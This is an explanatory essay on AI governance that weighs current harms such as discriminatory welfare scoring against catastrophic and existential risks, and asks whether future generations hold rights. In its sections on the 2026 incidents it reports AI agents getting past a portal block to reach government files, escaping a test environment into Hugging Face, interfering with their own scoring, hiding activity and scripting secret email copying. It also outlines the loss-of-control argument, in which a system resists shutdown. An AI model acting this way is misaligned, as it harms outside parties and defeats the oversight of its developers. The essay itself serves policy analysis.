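# Current harms, long-term risks and the rights of future generations in AI governance

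## The two disputes and the terms they use

Calls for governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rest on two different concerns. One is current harms, meaning damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups. The usual examples are discrimination and loss of privacy. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that scores claims for likely fraud, and the developers built it from the records of past investigations, which fell mostly on one ethnic group. Members of that group now get higher scores than other claimants in the same circumstances. The agency stops a woman's payments because of her score, and she may never learn that a score existed. Errors by automated systems have also put real people in jail. The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023) includes the case of Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, who was jailed for nearly a week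 after a facial recognition system wrongly linked him to purse thefts in a state he had never visited.

The other concern is about systems more capable than today's. Developers might build a system that plans and acts better than people do, discover that it is pursuing a goal they never intended, and be unable to switch it off. No such disaster has happened yet, and experts disagree about whether one will. Possible large-scale harm from more capable AI is usually called long-term risk, although some who fear it expect it within a few years.

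People who want regulation disagree about which of these concerns should come first. A second, more technical dispute is about the legal basis for acting on the larger dangers, particularly whether people not yet born have human rights that bind governments now.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of societies. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not be existential.

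In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who warn of extinction, and Joy Buolamwini among the critics. In her book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini moves from lethal weapons to structural violence without marking the difference. Swoboda and colleagues also note that philosophers like Toby Ord count other outcomes as existential too, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Since the AI debate is mostly about extinction, they would use "existential" only for that. The wider sense is worth keeping in a discussion of rights, because people born into a permanent dystopia could have claims against someone, whereas extinction would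 leave nobody to hold such claims.

One way AI might cause extinction is through accident or misuse. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, and the system would not need to be cleverer than its users. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily got a system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

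The route that gets more attention is loss of control, and the reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a system to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, a system will probably adopt certain intermediate ones, because they help with almost any goal. Staying in operation is one of these, and acquiring resources is another.
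3. A system able to improve its own design could become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. When people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist, since a shutdown or a new goal would stop it from achieving the old one.
5. By then it can out-plan the people trying to correct it, and they fail.

In this form the argument needs every step, so an objector can attack it at any of them.

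### How the disagreement became public in 2023

Academics had argued about these dangers for years; the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The public quarrel began in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and they asked for outside audits and for liability when AI causes harm. But they also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 2,000 people had signed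 by the end of that month, and 31,810 had by August 2026.

The letter's drafters cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Its authors objected to the letter in a reply of 31 March, published by the research institute DAIR (DAIR Institute, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and pointed out that they had proposed this themselves. But they complained that the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

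They also attacked longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. They argued that talk of a future apocalypse distracts people from present exploitation. This is an early statement of what philosophers now call the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political will away from current harms. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

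Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement was deliberately short so that people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it together. It did not mention current harms, although the Center's staff wrote in the press release that it was crucial to address those too.

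Some of the Center's own research fellows thought this point needed more emphasis. In The Boston Globe in July, they criticised Hinton for telling CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. They called it a mistake to think that work on future risks rules out work on present ones, because both kinds of risk arise from companies' incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. The camps therefore did not divide simply by organisation.

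The British government then convened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, named Amnesty International, Privacy International and the main American and European trade union confederations among the signatories. The TUC, the British union federation that helped to coordinate the letter, published the full text. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" too focused on remote risks, and they described harms that people feel "in the here and now", such as an algorithm firing a worker or a lender profiling an applicant by postcode. They also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

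Damini Satija of Amnesty International objected to a situation similar to the invented case of the welfare claimant. In an Amnesty International UK statement on the summit's first day, she said that Sunak had promoted AI tools to combat benefit fraud a week earlier while neglecting research on how such systems discriminate.

The governments at the summit put both concerns into their joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The 28 countries and the European Union recognised the need to address human rights, bias and privacy, and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But the specific agenda at the end of the declaration is about the risks of the most capable systems, while on bias and privacy the governments affirmed that action was urgent and welcomed work elsewhere. This unequal treatment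 gives the protesters' complaint some support.

By late 2026 the dispute looks different, mainly because developers have now lost control of AI systems in real incidents. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", as Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* records. He asked for independent verification and for red lines agreed between countries, and in the same speech he raised the effects of AI on employment, democracy and the environment. A day later the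 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The old objection returned at once in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, which argues that such warnings help people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up kill lists in Gaza. The same magazine also ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which calls for aggressive regulation because of the summer's incidents. Those incidents show that a developer can lose control of its agents for a time, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction; even the second article concedes that the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence.

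### What a human right is in law

In human rights law, a human right is a claim that a person has simply as a human being and that someone else has a legal duty to honour. The person with the claim is the rights-holder, and whoever owes the duty is the duty-bearer. The duty-bearer is mainly the state.

Lawyers commonly divide the state's duties into duties to respect, to protect and to fulfil. To respect a right is to refrain from violating it, so the welfare agency must not run a scoring system that discriminates. To protect a right is to stop others from violating it. A state fails in this duty if it lets private lenders use discriminatory software, with no law against it and no regulator to enforce one, even if no official has discriminated. To fulfil a right is to provide what people need to enjoy it, such as a tribunal that can hear the claimant's appeal and order the agency to pay her.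 Courts use the term "positive obligation" for a state's duty to take steps to protect a right, beyond not violating it. Much of the argument about AI concerns positive obligations, since private companies build most of the highly capable systems.

How strongly these duties bind depends on their source. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The main treaties here are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which covers the rights to life and privacy, among others, and regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Soft law consists of declarations and expert principles that guide interpretation but do not bind states as treaties do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as soft law, and states later wrote most of its content into treaties. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group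 of experts adopted in 2023, are also soft law. A judge may cite soft law when the meaning of a treaty is unclear, but a government does not break international law just by ignoring soft law.

Companies do not ratify treaties, and for that reason human rights law reaches them mostly through states. A person who believes that a company's AI system has violated her rights cannot sue the company in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. She can sue under national law, for instance a statute on discrimination or data protection, if her state has passed one. If it has not, her complaint under the treaty is against the state, for failing to protect her. (Courts in some countries do apply certain constitutional rights directly to private parties, but this is the exception.)

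The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, add a responsibility for companies themselves to respect human rights. They too are soft law. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the UN human rights office has advised states to use a mix of regulation and incentives, in line with the Guiding Principles, to hold companies accountable for AI. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), reports that up to July 2023 neither governments nor companies had given this framework much prominence in their AI initiatives.

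### Where the two disputes meet

One dispute is about whether regulators should deal first with the harms AI is doing now or with the catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. The other is about whether people who do not exist yet, but will, have human rights that bind governments today. These future generations do not include children already born, who have rights like anyone else alive, even though they may live to see dangers that their parents will not.

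The first question is about priorities and the second is about law, but the answer to the second affects whether the first is only a matter of policy. If future people have no enforceable rights, a government that does little about the risk of extinction may be making a terrible choice, but as far as those people are concerned it is a policy choice, like choosing between a railway and a hospital. If they do have such rights, the government owes them something, and a court might be able to order it to act. A right is enforceable only if somebody can bring a claim about it before a court or similar body, and lawyers call the legal entitlement to do so standing. Because future people cannot yet speak for themselves, somebody else would need standing to speak for them.

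A legal duty would also change who has to be persuaded. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which works on the rights of people whom automated systems affect. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks are real, but they reject a method of setting priorities in which a small chance of extinction, multiplied by an enormous number of future lives, outweighs everything owed to people now. In their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh basic rights. An argument from the rights of future people would not need that multiplication, so AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic would not defeat it.

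Rights for future generations would not settle whether current harms or long-term risks come first. The welfare claimant also has rights, and the state would have to meet its duties to her and to future generations with the same budget and officials. The legal case for preventing a catastrophe also does not depend entirely on people not yet born, because a disaster caused by AI in the next ten years would kill people who are alive today and already have a right to life.

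## What "near-term" and "long-term" distinguish

Disasters that could kill people alive today are still called long-term because the term has several meanings, and people who use it switch between them. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared the definitions then in use and found that even a single author might define "near-term" and "long-term" by different standards. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. If a company released a much more advanced system next spring, the resulting problems would be long-term by Brundage's second definition and, within weeks, also near-term by his first.

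Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the labels conflate: how capable the AI system is, when its effects on society occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. People usually use the labels to refer to capability and timing. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, since some people prefer to work on problems they can already observe, while others prefer those that could do the most damage. It is hard to do both because nobody has yet observed the worst outcomes, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the divide.

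Four familiar worries come out differently on these scales, although some of the placements are matters of judgement:

| Worry | Capability needed | When the impact falls | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current systems | Now | High; investigators can compare how applicants fare | Serious for each applicant, but society survives it |
| AI-assisted bioweapons | Current or somewhat better systems | Whenever someone succeeds, possibly soon | Uncertain; a design is not yet a working weapon | Mass deaths, possibly extinction |
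| Permanent mass surveillance | Mostly current systems | From now on, for generations | High for the surveillance, low for its permanence | Very large; existential if people can never escape it |
| Loss of control | Much more advanced systems, for the worst cases | Disputed | Low for a catastrophe; small incidents have happened | Up to extinction |

Only the hiring software is near-term in every column. Surveillance is the most awkward case for the labels, because governments can build it with technology already on sale and its effects could outlast everyone who built it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect cases like this when they assume that long-term effects need futuristic machines. They ask, for example, whether the injustices of today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible. (Whether lasting surveillance would wrong people not yet born is a further question.)

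Bioweapons count as a "long-term" risk because of the possible death toll, although the means to make them may be close at hand. Swoboda and colleagues point out that gene synthesis is getting cheaper and more accessible, so a small group with expert guidance from a chatbot might manage what once required a state laboratory.

### How far away "long-term" is

Confusion about timing has led the two sides of at least one debate to argue about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect such a system soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never said it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist,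 put the sceptical view more directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted whether anyone can usefully work on a problem so far removed from present experience, and a forecast alone would not resolve that doubt.

Forecasts still affect priorities, because the faster someone expects AI to progress, the less time they think there is to deal with today's problems before harder ones arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that much of the argument over advanced AI is about whether large advances are possible any time soon.

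The dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems can now do tasks that take a skilled person one day. If the length of task they can do doubles every four months, they will do 64-day tasks in two years. If it doubles once a year, that will take six years.

A system could also become dangerous well before it matched people at every kind of work. For example, it might be able to design a pathogen but still be worse than most lawyers at legal work. Risks called "long-term" may also be close. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he described a danger for this decade. Even a disaster in 2050 would affect many people alive today, since someone aged 30 in 2026 will be 54 by then.

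### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

The usual argument about loss of control ends in a single disaster, when people try to stop an AI system and fail. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the risk of such an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe decisive existential risk. Her main example is Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills the people who might switch it off and turns everything within reach, including their bodies, into paperclips.

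She contrasts this with accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some further shock brings about a collapse with no recovery. Her mechanism works like this:

1. Different AI systems each do limited damage in their own area. One floods the news with faked videos, while another makes a trading error.
2. The damage spreads through existing connections between institutions. Other trading programs react to the error, for example, and the losses reach firms that had nothing to do with it.
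3. Damage from different sources combines, and some of it feeds on itself. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Institutions lose their capacity to correct themselves, so each new disruption does more harm than the same disruption would have done earlier.
5. A triggering event pushes the weakened system past a tipping point, and the failures spread faster than anyone can contain them.

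Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people can no longer tell real documents from synthetic ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who have stopped trusting the authorities riot, and governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

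The scenario's trigger, an attack on three continents at once, is itself a major disruption, and private laboratories in the scenario are also using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Without these two elements, it is much less clear that fake videos, surveillance and unemployment would end civilisation rather than make life much worse.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, as her definition requires. She also proposes a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which is easier to accept because it doesn't require the collapse to be permanent. She responds to the complaint that her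 model is too complex to predict anything by saying that complexity is a reason for better monitoring, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, there is little basis for saying how likely the process is.

If even the weaker version is right, some current harms are early stages of a catastrophe, and a government that reduces those harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh calls a strict division between current harms and catastrophic risks, like the one in Hinton's remark about Gebru, "epistemically unsound".

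But her argument only partly connects the subjects. She accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and a job applicant rejected by faulty hiring software has a complaint whether or not the rejection weakens democracy. Repairing that software also would not stop the paperclip machine. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced development. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many bodies monitor their own sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

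### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how the labels fail in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

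The portal blocked the agent's request, but the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government files on an Australian health portal, but the evidence so far does not show a privacy breach. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records or personal information. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records.

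This is a near-term event on all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales. The system already existed, the effect was immediate, nobody disputes that it happened, and the known damage was small. But it is also evidence about control, because the agent had an ordinary task, met an obstacle and broke through it. The argument about loss of control predicts this kind of intermediate step.

OpenAI and the Australian government were also slow to find out. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese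 complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

The incident provides much less evidence about the later steps of the argument. No account describes the agent resisting an attempt to correct it or switch it off, and a public model with normal safeguards might have stopped when the portal blocked it. Still, a regulator who had to file the case under one label would miss part of why it matters. It looks minor as a data-security failure at a health agency, but it is more worrying that the developer took weeks to learn what its own system had done.

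### What counts as AI safety

Researchers have a similar dispute over what "AI safety" covers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) follows a common usage in which the "AI-Ethics community" works mainly on immediate impacts and the "AI-Safety community" on existential threats. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, reject that division. They argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a terrorist attack. They call this the Safety Conception. Its main rival is the Catastrophic Conception, on which AI safety is only, or at least centrally, about catastrophic harm from future systems.

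They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether using it would help to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that the methods are much the same whatever the risk. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. A definition that covered only the bomb instructions would hide this common cause.

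Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument concerns funding and political influence. If "safety" means preventing catastrophe, funders pass over work on present harms without considering its merits, and politicians who want advice on safety do not invite the people who study discrimination. Companies can also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

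Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research on catastrophes would then lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it promised to reduce harm the most, though they suspect that it does not. Their argument assumes that funders can compare the two kinds of work fairly, but they also say that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that exist. A committee choosing on merit might therefore favour work on present harms simply because it can measure the results.

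Even their broad definition does not cover everything that matters about current harms. They exclude work whose main purpose is justice for people AI has already harmed, because it addresses a past wrong and does not aim to reduce future harm. The woman whose welfare payments stopped because of a score wants her money and an explanation, and she would not get either from a safer scoring system next year.

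There is also a reason to keep some boundary between the fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) favour joint work on shared problems, but they warn that a "forced synthesis" could dilute independent lines of inquiry, and they think separate communities may notice different things. To measure the current separation, they collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, but this figure overstates the problem, since a specialised paper on measuring bias may have no reason to discuss superintelligence.

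Kasirzadeh's two papers are compatible, because risks can be connected without every researcher having to study both. Air pollution causes heart disease, for example, but cardiologists and atmospheric chemists hold separate conferences. Some researchers do need to study how one risk leads to another, and only 59 papers in the sample were classified as engaging with both fields and trying to bring them together.

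## The case for putting current harms first

Even if the risks are closely connected, a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose which to address first. People who favor current harms give four reasons, often together. They say that these harms are more certain, that they fall on people who are already badly off, that talk of extinction serves the companies' interests, and that making rules for today's systems is the best preparation for regulating future ones. These reasons are independent, so a critic who is wrong about the companies' motives may still be right about the woman who lost her welfare payments.

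### Certainty

The argument from certainty goes like this:

1. A regulator cannot tackle every problem at once, so it should begin with problems that it has good evidence for and knows how to reduce.
2. For harms such as discrimination or faulty medical software, investigators can point to victims and often to a cause.
3. For a catastrophe caused by AI, there is so far only conjecture.
4. The regulator should therefore begin with current harms.

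Good evidence about how a tool fails can help regulators write useful rules, as a case from American hospitals shows. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the tests, then, it was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed. A regulator who knows this can, for example, require developers to test such tools only on information available before the diagnosis.

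Nobody can study an AI catastrophe in this way. Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp point out in AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper that the probabilities in this debate are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, not frequencies like those of coin flips. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous damage by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. By "speculative" they mean that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, although more research might tell us.

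*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes a similar case using economics. Officials who compare policies normally discount future effects, partly because those effects may never happen. At 3% a year, €1 million of damage a century from now counts as about €52,000 today. CEPS accuses longtermists of setting the rate at zero, so that one remote catastrophe outweighs everything else. This is a little unfair, since longtermists can value future people equally and still discount for the chance that a harm never happens. And at the same 3% rate, €1 million of damage ten years from now counts as about €744,000, so discounting matters much less if the catastrophe is close.

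A bigger problem for the certainty argument is that the evidence it requires arrives only after the damage. A hospital can replace a bad sepsis tool, but Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent system. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also counts against ignoring speculative risks. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They were right to keep watching it even though the true risk might have been zero, and further measurements settled the matter.

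Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they think a measure needs stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. Requiring a licence for every powerful AI model would restrict many companies and their customers, whereas tracking an asteroid restricts nobody. Their earlier essay appeals to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The certainty argument is much more plausible in this form, which allows a regulator to prepare for catastrophes but limits how far it may restrict people based on a forecast.

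### What the incidents of 2026 change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also state the sceptics' premises openly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

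If AI is normal in this sense, they argue, entrenched discrimination, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophe, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they doubt that such harms could add up to an existential risk. They oppose drastic controls on advanced AI. A review in Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

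They also argued against fearing the paperclip machine, because a system has to perform well on less important work before an organisation trusts it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of testing. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises what outside investigators found. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate test environments, and some of the tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided the work and reached the internet. Some tried to interfere with their own scoring, and others looked for ways to hide what they were doing. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss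 of control’*, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

Three sceptical premises now look weak: that loss of control is pure conjecture, that testing will catch bad behaviour before it harms outsiders, and that companies will take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, saying they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing and were too confident about precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

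Other premises still hold. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but warn that these methods need more investment to keep up with more capable agents. They also point out that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, as one would expect if the danger grows gradually. The incidents also provide no frequency from which to calculate the odds of extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that similar losses of control could easily occur in financial markets, but this is still a forecast.

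The premise that danger will arrive gradually is the weakest of these. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. Early failures are also useful warnings only while agents are bad at hiding them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

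Poor containment of AI agents now counts as a current harm by the certainty argument's standard, because it has a known victim, Hugging Face, and known remedies. The claim that it could lead to extinction is still conjecture.

### Justice

The argument from justice starts from the claim that AI errors fall most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged and least able to contest a decision or hire a lawyer. Whoever wronged these people owes them a correction and often compensation. Delay adds to the harm, because a family that has lost its income still has to pay rent. On this view, a government wrongs victims again if it makes them wait while it deals with possible future dangers. The argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

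The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known European example. Parents could claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority, which used a risk-scoring system to choose applications for closer checks. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials treated many parents as fraudsters over small mistakes in their paperwork and demanded the whole allowance back. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, but many parents then waited years for compensation.

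Software caused only part of the harm. A fair scoring system would have stopped the authority from singling out foreigners, but officials could still have ruined any parent who forgot a signature. Responsibility for that lay with the people who set and enforced the repayment rules. The case supports the justice argument, but it also suggests that regulating AI will not be enough where the policy behind it is harsh.

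Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, by a group of human rights advocates, extends the argument to who gets consulted. They object that the debate about AI risk leaves out the people AI will affect most, including migrants, disabled people and the poor, and they want governments to require their involvement throughout a system's life. This could help uncover problems sooner. Parents whom the Dutch authority had wrongly accused knew something was wrong long before most politicians did.

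One objection is that a catastrophe would harm disadvantaged people too. Poor people often suffer most in pandemics and economic crises, and nobody would escape extinction. If justice means protecting those who are worst off, it may require work on catastrophic risks as well.

Defenders of the justice argument can reply that it concerns what the state owes to people it has already wronged. A city that wrongly fines a man €5,000 has to repay him, even if spending the money on flood defences would save more people from harm. This reply works well for redress, but less well for prevention. A rule that stops a company from buying biased hiring software next year compensates nobody for a past wrong, and it competes with other ways of preventing harm. Justice is a good reason to pay the Dutch parents promptly, but it does not by itself justify putting every rule about current AI ahead of every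 rule about future AI.

### Power

Some critics think that talk of extinction gives AI companies too much influence. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors and governments that the product is very powerful. Officials then turn to the company for expertise and let it help write the rules, which it can steer towards hypothetical future systems and away from the products it sells now. And if people come to think of AI as something that acts by itself, they may stop asking which company built and released it.

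In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does harm now and might destroy humanity later. He fears that regulating the present harms will reduce his profits, so he pays to promote thinkers who worry about the distant future. They say that institutes working on existential risk get much of their money from billionaires who are also developing advanced AI, but stress that they are not accusing longtermist philosophers of intending this result.

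Loi, Müller and Spielkamp give an example of political access. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, placed Max Katz in the office of the American senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence that the funder had a route to influential people, but not that Katz changed any policy or that the policy would have been better without him.

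The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, also treats the concentration of power in a few technology companies as a central problem in AI policy. Its concern would remain even if every executive were sincere, because it is about how much power they have.

Describing AI agents as "rogue" can obscure who is responsible for what they do. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the journalist Eoin Higgins, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), objects that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. Both are right that a company should not be able to blame its software. But the agents broke into another company's systems, and calling that a security failure does not make it harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan would make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would hold the companies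 responsible without requiring anyone to decide whether the agents had "gone rogue".

A speaker's motive, however, does not show that a claim is false. Someone who sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but the danger of fire is real. The seller's interest is a good reason to get a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell. Similarly, a company's warning about an unreleased model deserves caution if only the company has tested it. The Hugging Face break-in is different because outside investigators examined it and the victim could confirm it.

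Companies' motives are also harder to infer than the power argument assumes. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged, in a complaint to the US financial regulator, that the company's staff agreements prevented employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Such agreements would make little sense for a company trying to exaggerate those risks. Other companies profit from playing the dangers down. After the Hugging Face incident, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, as security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* interpreted the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on such models. If commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, these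 companies' reassurances would be discredited too.

#### The TESCREAL argument

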